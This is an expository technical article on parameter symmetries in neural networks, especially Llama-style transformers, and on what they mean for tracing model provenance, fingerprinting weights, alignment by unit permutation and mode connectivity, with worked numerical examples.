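# Weight-space symmetries and what they mean for identifying models and detecting tampering

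## What it can mean for two models to be the same

A neural network is a fixed recipe of arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Training begins from random weights and shifts them step by step until the outputs are useful, and a developer who releases a model publishes a file of the values at which training stopped. Many different files can give the same network. Anyone who reorders the network's internal units, and reorders the connections on either side to match, gets a new file and exactly the old outputs. Some rescalings and changes of coordinates work the same way. A change of this kind is a parameter symmetry. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define it by the equation

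f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x),

in which θ is the full set of weights, g the change and x the input. The equation has to hold for every input and every setting of the weights.

Symmetries make it harder to trace which model another came from, detect alterations to a released file, merge two models, and compare what two networks have learned. Each task involves comparing two sets of weights, and the individual numbers can differ greatly even when the models behave identically. The tasks also rely on different ideas of sameness, which are easy to confuse.

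### The parts of a transformer language model

Most current language models are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in Meta's Llama family, which strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary, and the number of entries in each vector is the model's width.

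Each token's vector then travels through a stack of layers, and every layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. A block does not overwrite the vector. It reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

new h = h + F(RMSNorm(h)).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. The blocks pass information to one another only through the stream, so a change to its coordinates requires a matching change in every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.

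RMSNorm keeps the size of the numbers in check. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, defined it as division by the vector's root mean square and multiplication by a learned gain gᵢ for each coordinate:

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / √((h₁² + … + hₙ²)/n).

A matrix multiplication always follows, so anyone can fold the gains into that matrix and set them all to 1. This gives two sets of weights that compute the same function.

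The attention block moves information between tokens. Each of its several heads has a query matrix, a key matrix and a value matrix (W_Q, W_K and W_V) that turn a token's vector into three shorter ones. The head takes the dot product of a token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, converts these scores into proportions that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. An output matrix, W_O, carries the heads' results back into the residual stream. The dot product alone does not account for word order. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) adds this information with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product then also depends on how far apart two tokens are. The designer fixes these angles in advance, and they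 differ from pair to pair, which limits how freely one can rearrange query and key coordinates.

The feed-forward block works on each token separately:

FFN(x) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)].

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that barely changes large positive numbers and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The W_gate half acts as a gate on the W_up half. Each hidden unit of the block has one row of W_gate, one row of W_up and one column of W_down. After the last layer, a final RMSNorm and a prediction head turn the stream into a score for every possible next token.

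The smallest model in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) has 24 layers, a width of 1,024, 3,072 hidden units in each feed-forward block and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The seven matrices in each layer account for about 327.2 million weights in total, and the embedding table, which is also the prediction head, adds another 32.8 million. The gains number roughly 50,000, or about one weight in 7,000. Some new models depart from this template. Upstage's Solar Open 2, for example, has three layers of a different attention mechanism for each layer of the familiar kind (Raschka, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, 2026).

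Work on symmetries often uses two kinds of matrix. A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying a vector by it reorders the entries. An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying by Q rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, and multiplying by Qᵀ undoes this. Every permutation matrix is orthogonal, but most orthogonal matrices mix coordinates instead of only reordering them.

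### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

output = v · ReLU(Wx).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), one for each hidden unit, and let v = (2, 5). For the input (1, 1), the hidden units receive 3 and 2. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 2·3 + 5·2 = 16.

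We now swap the two units, moving their rows in W and their entries in v together. We then multiply the incoming weights of the unit that is now first by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The table shows the model after each change and, for contrast, the original with one weight slightly increased. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences over all six weights.

| Version | Rows of W | v | Hidden values at (1, 1) | Output | Distance from original |
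|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) and (3, −1) | (2, 5) | 3, 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Units swapped | (3, −1) and (1, 2) | (5, 2) | 2, 3 | 16 | 6.6 |
| Swapped and rescaled | (30, −10) and (1, 2) | (0.5, 2) | 20, 3 | 16 | 31.8 |
| Original, one weight increased | (1, 2) and (3, −1) | (2, 5.1) | 3, 2 | 16.2 | 0.1 |

The first three versions agree on every input, not just the one that gives 16. ReLU(10z) equals 10·ReLU(z) for any z, so dividing by 10 always cancels the multiplication. For example, the input (0, 1), which switches one unit off, gives 4 in all three. (A factor of −10 would not work, because ReLU treats positive and negative values differently.) The file's hash, a short checksum computed from its bytes, is different for each of the four versions. Distance is also a poor guide to behaviour, since a change of 31.8 leaves the function the same and a change of 0.1 alters it.

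On actual hardware, the equality holds only up to rounding. Computers round after nearly every operation, and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that changing the order of addition can therefore change the last bits of a long sum. Reordering 3,072 hidden units changes the order of addition, so two functionally equivalent models may disagree in the final digits. A test that compares their outputs has to allow for that.

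### Same file, same function, same origin

Two models are the same file if their bytes agree, and the same function if they give the same output for every input. They can also share an origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their training started from separately drawn random weights, even if both learned from the same data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on the sharing site Hugging Face, similarly counts a model as derived from another if it reuses the other's weights, but not if it reuses only the architecture or code.

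Developers derive one model from another in a few standard ways. Fine-tuning continues training on new data. For example, Cisco's Antares 1B is IBM's Granite 4.0 1B with further training for cybersecurity work. Pruning removes weights, units or whole layers. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights during training, so checkpoints from the same run also share an origin.

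| Second model, compared with the first | Same file | Same function | Same origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy with hidden units reordered | no | yes | yes |
| Quantized copy | no | nearly | yes |
| Fine-tuned copy | no | no | yes |
| Imitation trained from new random weights | no | roughly | no |
| Same recipe, new random start | no | no | no |

Two models with identical weight files can still compute different functions, because the file often leaves out settings that the surrounding software must supply. One such setting is the base number that determines RoPE's angles, which is 10,000 in the 360-million-weight model above and 500,000 in Open-1B. A program that loads a file with the wrong base computes a different function. Identical files also don't strictly prove a shared origin. Two people could independently write down the six whole numbers of the small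 network, though with hundreds of millions of weights such a coincidence is too unlikely to consider.

Models with different origins can also compute the same function. In the case of the small network, a second person could train another two-unit network from a new random start and arrive at the same function. The closest equivalent for language models is distillation, in which a developer trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Zhu and colleagues count the student and teacher as independent if the student starts from its own random weights, however similar their outputs are. In practice, the student often starts from a third model. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, has weights that descend from Qwen but learned its style of reasoning from DeepSeek. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) investigates what distilled models inherit from their teachers by tracing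 passages of their output to the upstream models behind them. Comparing a student's weights with its teacher's would not be the right way to detect this inheritance.

Licences can define descent more broadly still. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the report on a Tamil language model, cites a text-recognition model's licence that counts any model trained substantially on that model's output as a derivative. A developer could be fully independent by Zhu and colleagues' test and still have obligations under that licence.

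### Evidence of identity, and who needs it

What a tester can establish about two models depends on the kind of access available. White-box access lets the tester read the weights, as with open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The makers of closed models allow only black-box access, which means sending queries and seeing the replies. Parameter symmetries change the weights without changing any reply, so they complicate only methods that read the weights. Black-box methods avoid this problem, but fine-tuning can change the replies they rely on.

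Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, divide the evidence into two kinds. A fingerprint is a feature the model already has, such as a statistic of its weights or a habit in its answers, and the examiner judges how closely it resembles the same feature in a candidate source. A watermark is a signal that the owner plants before release and later looks for with a secret key. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, use "fingerprinting" as the general term and call the planted kind "invasive". Liu and colleagues found that one mechanism, a secret prompt that triggers a set response, has been called both a fingerprint and a watermark. Their division is more useful because it separates watermarks, which the owner must plan for, from evidence that is available even if the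 owner took no precautions.

Developers mostly want to know where a model came from. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a business customer had leaked it. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed from the weights that Miqu descends from Meta's Llama 2-70B, so both Mistral and Meta had an interest in its origin. Licensees, in turn, may have to show that they built their model themselves.

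In January 2026, during a South Korean competition to develop national foundation models, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of another start-up, alleged that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reported that his evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' normalization parameters. Upstage held a public verification meeting in reply. According to Digital Today, it also acknowledged that its inference code used parts of an openly licensed codebase, but this does not show where the weights came from. The similarity figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because normalization gains conventionally start at 1 in every model, and two unrelated lists of numbers that scatter by about 18% around a common positive average already have a cosine similarity near 97%.

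Auditors need to know whether two models compute the same function, as well as whether they share an origin. A safety evaluation carries over to a copy that computes the same function, but a fine-tuned descendant needs a new one. Auditors tracing a model's origin usually have more than one candidate parent, so *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the task as picking the true parents out of many candidates, and allows the answer "none of them". Mistakes can harm people, and *Stemma* (2026), which presents its own provenance test, warns that its scores are statistical evidence and should never be the sole basis for enforcement.

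Someone who downloads a model usually wants to know first whether the file is the one the developer published. A matching hash confirms this, but it cannot show that the developer trained the model as described. Rerunning the published recipe on ordinary systems cannot verify that either, because rounding differences between machines produce slightly different weights even from the same starting point. Donaghy and colleagues removed those differences for Open-1B by fixing the order of every operation, and released a checkpoint for every 100 steps so that outsiders can replay individual steps and compare the results bit for bit.

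## Which changes to the weights leave the function unchanged

Parameter symmetries form groups. If swapping two hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, then swapping them back also leaves it unchanged, as does any series of such swaps. A group contains the change that does nothing and the inverse of each of its members, and applying any two members in turn has the same effect as applying some single member. If F(θ) is the function that the weights θ compute, the equation that defines a parameter symmetry becomes F(g·θ) = F(θ) for every member g of the group and every θ.

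Applying every member of the group to θ gives the orbit of θ, and all the weights in an orbit are functionally equivalent. Weights outside the orbit might also compute the same function. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues call the full set of weights that compute a function its fibre, and they call a symmetry group complete if every orbit is the whole fibre. If no member of the group turns one model's weights into another's, the two functions must differ when the group is complete, but they might still be the same when it is incomplete.

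### Hidden units

Take a plain feed-forward block W₂σ(W₁x), in which σ applies the same activation function to every hidden unit. Its best-known symmetries all follow one pattern. Suppose that multiplying by an invertible matrix A before the activation has the same effect as multiplying by some invertible matrix A′ after it, so that σ(Az) = A′σ(z). Then replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A′⁻¹ preserves the output:

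W₂A′⁻¹ σ(AW₁x) = W₂A′⁻¹A′ σ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The activation determines which matrices qualify. Permutation matrices always do, because σ treats all units alike, so reordering the units before or after applying it gives the same result. A layer of m units therefore has m! equivalent orderings, all different unless two units have identical weights. For 3,072 units, that is about 10⁹³⁸¹. Each layer of a 24-layer model can be reordered independently, so the number of equivalent weight files has more than 225,000 digits.

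For ReLU, diagonal matrices with positive entries also qualify, and they rescale each unit by its own factor. The activation tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit therefore leaves the function unchanged. Each of the m units can be flipped independently, which multiplies the number of copies by 2ᵐ. If the block had no activation, any invertible matrix would qualify.

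In the gated block of Llama-style models, reordering the hidden units without changing the function requires reordering the rows of W_gate, the rows of W_up and the columns of W_down in the same way. The block multiplies the gate and up outputs entry by entry, and Zhu and colleagues conjecture that, in general, reordering the gate rows changes the output unless the up rows are reordered to match. The up half has no activation, so multiplying a row of W_up by any non-zero factor c, even a negative one, and dividing the matching column of W_down by c changes nothing. The same rescaling does not work for W_gate, because doubling the input to SiLU does not double its output (SiLU(1) is about 0.73 and SiLU(2) is about 1.76).

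Rotating the hidden units also fails to leave the function unchanged, at least if only the weights change. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses symmetries to store models in fewer bits, notes that the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation placed just before W_down. The activation and the entry-by-entry product come between that rotation and the earlier matrices, so the software would have to apply the rotation every time the model runs.

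### Attention heads

An attention head scores two tokens x and y by the dot product of a query W_Q x and a key W_K y, which equals xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y. Only the product in brackets matters. For any invertible matrix A of the head's size, replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K leaves that product as it was:

(AW_Q)ᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K = W_QᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K = W_QᵀW_K.

The values allow a similar change. The head takes a weighted average of the vectors W_V x and multiplies the result by its part of W_O. Multiplying every vector by an invertible matrix B multiplies their average by B too, so replacing W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. The heads can also be reordered, because the block adds up their contributions.

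*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem that an attention block without position information has only these symmetries if two conditions hold. Every matrix must have full rank, meaning that none of the head's coordinates is a combination of the others, and no two heads may have the same query-key product. Almost all weight settings meet both conditions.

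Rotary encoding removes most of the freedom in the query-key product. It places a matrix R between the two factors, so that the score becomes xᵀW_QᵀRW_K y. R turns each pair of coordinates by an angle that depends on the distance between the tokens. The change A now cancels only if

AᵀR(Aᵀ)⁻¹ = R

at every distance, or in other words only if Aᵀ and R give the same product in either order. A matrix that mixed two pairs would fail, because different pairs turn at different speeds. Within one pair, the matrices that commute with every rotation have rows (a, −b) and (b, a), and they rotate the pair and scale it. Tran and colleagues prove that these 2×2 blocks, the value-output changes and the order of the heads make up the full symmetry of rotary attention.

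For a head with 128 coordinates, RoPE reduces the query-key freedom from 128² = 16,384 adjustable numbers to 128, two for each pair of coordinates. The value-output freedom stays at 16,384 because RoPE does not act on values. The older sinusoidal encoding reduces neither freedom, since it only adds a position vector to each token before attention begins.

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. *GaugeQuant* notes that all the heads in a group must use the same value rotation. If four query heads share each value matrix, a layer has a quarter as many independent choices of B.

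### The residual stream

A change inside a head or a feed-forward block need not affect anything outside it, but a change to the coordinates of the residual stream, which all the blocks share, must be the same from the embedding table to the prediction head. For permutations, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* that reordering the columns of the embedding table requires the same reordering for the inputs of every query, key, value and first-stage feed-forward matrix, the outputs of every W_O and W_down, every list of gains, and the prediction head. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that giving each layer its own coordinates would require a different architecture, with an extra rotation on each skip connection (the path that carries the stream around a block).

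Rotating the stream takes an extra step compared with reordering it, because RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a separate gain. We first fold the gains into the next matrix. Let N(h) be the vector h divided by its root mean square, and let G be the diagonal matrix of gains, so that RMSNorm(h) = G N(h). Each matrix W that reads the stream then becomes Ŵ = WG, and the gains become 1.

Now choose an orthogonal matrix Q, and replace every token's embedding e with Qe. The first block receives Qh where it used to receive h. Q preserves lengths, so the root mean square is the same as before, and

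N(Qh) = Q N(h).

Replace every matrix Ŵ that reads the stream with ŴQᵀ. Since QᵀQ = I,

ŴQᵀ N(Qh) = ŴQᵀQ N(h) = Ŵ N(h).

The queries, keys, values and hidden units therefore have exactly their old values, and everything non-linear inside the block (the softmax that turns attention scores into proportions, and SiLU) acts on the same numbers as before. Finally, replace W_O with QW_O and W_down with QW_down. A block that used to add b to the stream now adds Qb, and the new total is

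Qh + Qb = Q(h + b).

This is the old total, rotated by Q. The same argument applies to every later block. The prediction head absorbs the final gains and a factor of Qᵀ, so the scores are unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues prove a slightly more general version. After the rotation, one can replace the gains with any non-zero G′ and compensate by dividing G′ out of the next matrix, which becomes WGQᵀG′⁻¹. Models that compute the same function can therefore have different gains. This further weakens the gain comparison in the dispute over Solar Open 100B, because a copy could have entirely different gains and an unrelated model could have identical ones.

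In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach the stricter conclusion that RMSNorm in general allows only permutations, sign flips and an overall scaling. They require that rotating the norm's input have the same effect as rotating its output, which is possible only if QGQᵀ is diagonal. With two coordinates, gains of 1 and 2 and a rotation of 45 degrees, QGQᵀ has rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), which no choice of gains can produce. Their conclusion is correct for the norm alone, but other rotations can also preserve the model's output because the matrices after the norm can absorb both the gains and the rotation.

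Some architectures restrict the rotation. If a model uses the same table for its embeddings and its prediction head, absorbing the final gains into the head also changes the embeddings. A general rotation then requires separate tables, unless the final gains are all equal. Older transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing. According to *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, the rotation in these models must leave the vector (1, 1, …, 1) fixed, so the available rotations are those of a space with one fewer dimension.

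### A list of six, and what it leaves out

Zhu and colleagues collected six output-preserving transformations of Llama-style models, which they label T1 to T6.

| Label | Change | Weights that change | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Permutation of the embedding coordinates | Embedding table, prediction head, all gains, and every matrix that reads or writes the stream | One permutation for the whole model |
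| T2 | Permutation of the feed-forward hidden units | Rows of W_gate and W_up, columns of W_down | A separate permutation for each layer |
| T3 | Rotation of the embedding coordinates | The same matrices as T1, with the gains absorbed | One rotation for the whole model |
| T4 | Rotation of queries and keys | W_Q and W_K | A separate rotation for each layer |
| T5 | Replacement of the normalization gains | All gains, and the matrices that follow them | A separate choice for each norm |
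| T6 | Scaling of the feed-forward block | W_up multiplied by c, W_down divided by c | A separate factor for each layer |

Zhu and colleagues allow any orthogonal matrix in T4, which is incorrect for an actual Llama model. Their proof omits the rotary matrix R from the attention scores. In Llama, only rotations within RoPE's coordinate pairs preserve the scores, as Tran and colleagues, Fernandez and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues all found. A rotation that mixed coordinates from different heads would change the function even without RoPE, because each head computes its own softmax.

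Zhu and colleagues warn that the list may not be exhaustive, and it does omit reordering the heads and the invertible changes between values and outputs. T6 uses one factor for a whole layer, although every hidden unit can have its own. The list also omits adding the same vector u to every row of the prediction head, which changes every token's score by the same amount. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so it preserves the function only if the output is taken to be the probabilities rather than the scores. Even without these additions, T3 and T5 together defeat an earlier family of fingerprints built from products of weight matrices.

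The continuous symmetries can change every number in a file, but they account for a small part of the space of possible models. Llama 2-7B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 heads of 128 coordinates in each layer. Its value-output changes have 128² adjustable numbers per head, or about 16.8 million across the model. The rotation of the stream adds 4,096 × 4,095 / 2, or about 8.4 million, and the feed-forward scalings, gains and query-key blocks add about 750,000. The total is roughly 26 million, or about 0.4% of the model's 6.7 billion dimensions. Almost all the rest can distinguish one function from another.

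### Whether the known symmetries are all there are

Mathematicians have proved for some simple networks that the known symmetries are the only ones. Hecht-Nielsen described the permutation copies in 1990 and proved that a search for good weights can stay within a region where no two points are copies of each other. In 1992 Sussmann proved that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function and have no redundant units, they have the same number of units and differ only by a permutation and sign flips. The theorem excludes redundant units because some of their weights can change without affecting the function. For example, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights.

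ReLU networks can also have equivalences that don't come from rescaling or permutation, which researchers call hidden symmetries. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single unit ReLU(ax + b). When a = 0, its output is always zero whether b is 0 or −1, but no rescaling or permutation turns one setting into the other.

Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that when no layer of a ReLU network is wider than the one before it, a set of weights with non-zero volume has no hidden symmetries, meaning none besides permutation and positive rescaling. Their proof leaves open whether the remaining weights have any. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. Rolnick and Kording showed, also in 2020, that under an added assumption about those regions, the boundaries between them determine the weights up to permutation and rescaling. Later experiments by Grigsby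 and colleagues suggest that hidden symmetries are rarer in wider networks and more common in deeper ones. Large language models are both wide and deep, and most do not use ReLU, so these results give little direct guidance about them.

The theorem on rotary attention covers a single attention block that can receive any sequence of vectors. Inside a trained transformer, a block receives only what the earlier blocks produce. If those vectors have no component in some direction, the weights applied to that direction can change without affecting the output. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) combines the full symmetry group of attention with permutations of the feed-forward units. This does not cover a whole transformer block, because rescaling and normalization add further symmetries, and the paper leaves the complete group to future work. Zhu and colleagues write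 that they cannot fully enumerate the output-preserving transformations of any non-trivial deep model. They design their test with the aim of making it robust to all of them, but cannot guarantee that it is.

More recently, Wang and Wang report in *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) that they have completely characterised the symmetry group of "canonical transformer architectures", including those with RoPE. This would cover the standard design, but theorems of this type usually exclude exceptional weights, as the full-rank condition for attention does. Derived models can have such weights. Pruning, for example, may set whole rows to zero, and a head with a zero row no longer has full rank. It is therefore safest to treat any list of symmetries as a minimum, because a quantity that stays the same under every known symmetry might still change under one that the list omits.

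### Changes that preserve the output on some inputs only

Many more weight changes are possible if the output must stay the same only on a chosen set of inputs. Zhao, Walters and colleagues call these data-dependent symmetries in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026). They are not parameter symmetries in the strict sense, because the outputs may differ on any other input.

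In the small network from the worked example, changing the outgoing weights can preserve the output for one input but alter it for another. The outgoing weights are v = (2, 5), and for the input (1, 1) the hidden values are 3 and 2, so the output is 16. Reducing the second outgoing weight from 5 to 2 lowers the second unit's contribution from 10 to 4. Raising the first outgoing weight from 2 to 4 makes up the difference, since 4·3 + 2·2 = 16. For the input (0, 1), however, the original network outputs 4 and the new one outputs 8.

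Zhao, Walters and colleagues generalise this to any number k of inputs, provided that the block has more than k hidden units. k of these units act as compensators, and their hidden values on the k inputs must form an invertible k×k matrix. The other units' weights can then change in any way, and solving a set of linear equations gives the compensators outgoing weights that restore the block's original output on all k inputs. Changing a single incoming or outgoing weight of one other unit therefore changes the weights of at most k + 1 units. If the rest of the network depends on these weights only through the block's output, the full model's output on those inputs also stays the same.

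The researchers also trained a separate network to find such changes without giving it this formula, and tested it on the open language models Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B. In one feed-forward block of Pythia-1B, the method altered one unit's incoming weights and the outgoing weights of the compensators, for a fixed passage of 16 tokens. The model's scores on that passage moved about 129 times less than under a random change of similar size. When the researchers kept the change to the first unit but removed the compensation, the scores moved 49 times more than with it. The selected weights changed by a median of only 0.069%, so the experiment does not show that a learned method can make large changes to a large model's weights. The exact formula works for changes of any size. In a small network with sigmoid activations, where the weights moved by a median of 12%, the outputs changed much more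 on fresh inputs than on the input the method was meant to protect.

Black-box tests can't prove that two models compute the same function, because the models may agree on every prompt in a test set and still differ on others. Agreement on a published test set is weaker evidence than agreement on one newly drawn for each comparison.

### Rounding and further training

All the equalities above are exact for real numbers, but rounding affects the symmetries to different degrees. A permutation keeps every stored number and changes only the order of some additions, so reversing it restores the original file exactly. A rotation or a rescaling usually produces new numbers that the computer has to round, and reversing it then gives a file close to the original but not identical. (Rescaling by a power of two is an exception, because it only changes the exponent of a binary number, as long as the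 result stays within range.)

Fernandez and colleagues made functionally equivalent copies of a Llama model with 7 billion weights stored in 16 bits. They ran the original and each copy on 1,000 sequences of 256 tokens and counted how often the most likely next token differed.

| Change to the model | Predicted tokens that differ |
|---|---|
| Permutation of heads and hidden units | 0.20% |
| Rotations in the query-key product | 0.18% |
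| Scaling of gains by factors from 0.1 to 10 | 0.24% |
| All three together | 1.77% |

The differences grow over the course of a text. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, the scaled copies disagreed with the original on 2.5% of the final tokens. An auditor who demanded identical text would therefore reject equivalent models, particularly in long outputs, where one different token can change everything that follows. Comparing the models' scores within a tolerance avoids this, but it accepts models whose functions differ by less than the tolerance.

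Functionally equivalent models can also stop being equivalent after further training. Adam, a standard training method, sets a separate step size for each weight from the history of that weight's gradients (how the error changes as the weight changes). Reordering the weights reorders the step sizes with them, so a model and its permuted copy remain permuted copies of each other if they receive the same fine-tuning. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) shows that this fails for rotations and rescalings, because they mix or stretch the coordinates in which Adam tracks gradients. Fine-tuning a model and its rotated copy on the same data with the same settings can therefore produce different functions.

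## Whether separately trained networks are the same up to reordering

Two networks trained on the same task from separate random starts often reach nearly the same accuracy, but they do not compute exactly the same function. They may still have learned much the same hidden units in a different order. Researchers test this by matching up the units and averaging the two sets of weights, because an average of corresponding units should work about as well as the units themselves.

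### The barrier between two models

Training lowers a model's loss, which measures its error on a set of examples. Two trained models have mode connectivity if some path between their weights keeps the loss low all the way. Garipov and colleagues found in 2018 that curved paths of this kind join almost any two trained networks. Requiring a straight path is much stricter. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues named this stricter property linear mode connectivity in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019).

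Every point on the straight line between θ_A and θ_B is a weighted average of the two. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along that line:

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max [ L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B) ], for λ from 0 to 1.

L is the loss and λ is the share of θ_A in the average. The two subtracted terms average the models' losses instead of their weights. If B is close to zero, the models are linearly connected.

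The small network with two hidden units shows that a barrier can separate two copies of one function. The original has incoming weights (1, 2) and (3, −1) and outgoing weights (2, 5), and the copy has the same units in the opposite order. In the average of the two, both units have incoming weights (2, 0.5) and an outgoing weight of 3.5. For the input (1, −3), the original's first unit receives −5 and outputs 0, and its second receives 6, so the network's output is 5·6 = 30. In the averaged network, both units receive 0.5, so the output is 3.5·0.5 + 3.5·0.5 = 3.5. If the correct answer is 30, the squared-error loss is 0 for both copies and about 702 at the midpoint between them.

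In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in unit order explain most barriers between networks trained independently by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights on small random batches of data. In the formal version given in *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022), SGD on a wide enough network will very probably find a solution in a certain set, and every solution in that set has a permutation that leaves almost no barrier between it and the others.

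Experiments on pairs of networks can't fully confirm that all solutions lie in one valley after reordering. If they do, a single permutation per network should work with all the others at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) shows that earlier evidence supported only a weaker claim, in which a network may need a different permutation for each partner. Its own evidence for the stronger claim is that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider.

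*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) also gives a proof for a much simpler case, networks with no activation functions and with invertible weight matrices. Invertible matrices have either a positive or a negative determinant, and any continuous path from one kind to the other passes through a matrix that isn't invertible. This can split the best solutions into disconnected pieces. Swapping two units flips the sign of the determinant, so a suitable permutation always brings two solutions into the same piece, though the path between them may still be curved.

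### Matching the units

Testing the conjecture requires a way to find good permutations. Suppose networks A and B each have a layer of three units, and the table gives the correlation between the outputs of each unit in A and each unit in B over the same inputs.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Pairing each unit of A with a different unit of B to get the highest total is a linear assignment problem. Choosing the best remaining pair each time fails here because it takes A1–B1 (0.9) and then A3–B3 (0.6), which leaves A2–B2 (0.2), for a total of 1.7. The best of the six possible pairings matches A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2.

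The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. It first replaces each entry with its shortfall from the highest entry in its row, so the rows become (0, 0.1, 0.8), (0, 0.6, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.3, 0). It then subtracts each column's smallest number from the whole column. Only the second column changes, from (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) to (0, 0.5, 0.2). Subtracting the same number from a whole row or column changes the total of every complete pairing equally, so the best pairing remains the best. The entries for A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3 are now all zero, and no total can be lower than zero, so this pairing is the best. If the zeros did not allow a complete pairing, the algorithm would adjust the rows and columns further until they did. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, which makes it practical even for a layer of 512 units with more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible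 orders.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents two alignment methods based on linear assignment. In one, activation matching, both networks process the same data, and the score for a pair of units is the sum of the products of their activations. Each layer has its own table of scores, so the method can match each layer's units separately.

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the permutation that brings B's weights closest to A's, or equivalently makes the dot product of the two lists of weights largest. If we write each unit in the small network as its incoming weights followed by its outgoing weight, the original has units (1, 2, 2) and (3, −1, 5). Its dot product with the swapped copy is 11 + 11 = 22 when units are paired by position, and 9 + 35 = 44 when each unit is paired with its own copy. Weight matching chooses the pairing with the larger dot product,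 which undoes the swap and removes the barrier.

In deeper networks, a layer's incoming weights come from units that may also need reordering, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of the others. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard when there are more than two weight matrices, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their method reorders one layer at a time by linear assignment, holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes, but the result might not be the best possible order. A third, much slower method searches for a permutation that gives the midpoint a low loss.

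### Results and the role of width

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between independent networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, weight matching removed it for ResNets (a common type of image network), but only very wide ones. On ImageNet, a far larger and more varied set of photographs, the barrier fell by 67%.

At ordinary widths, the ResNets still had a barrier after alignment. Ainsworth and colleagues also found barriers early in training, and they constructed a counterexample in which no permutation linearly connects one solution to another, though SGD would not normally find the solution they used. The conjecture therefore depends on both the architecture and which solutions SGD finds. Failing to find a permutation that removes the barrier does not refute the conjecture, because there are far too many permutations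 to rule out a better one.

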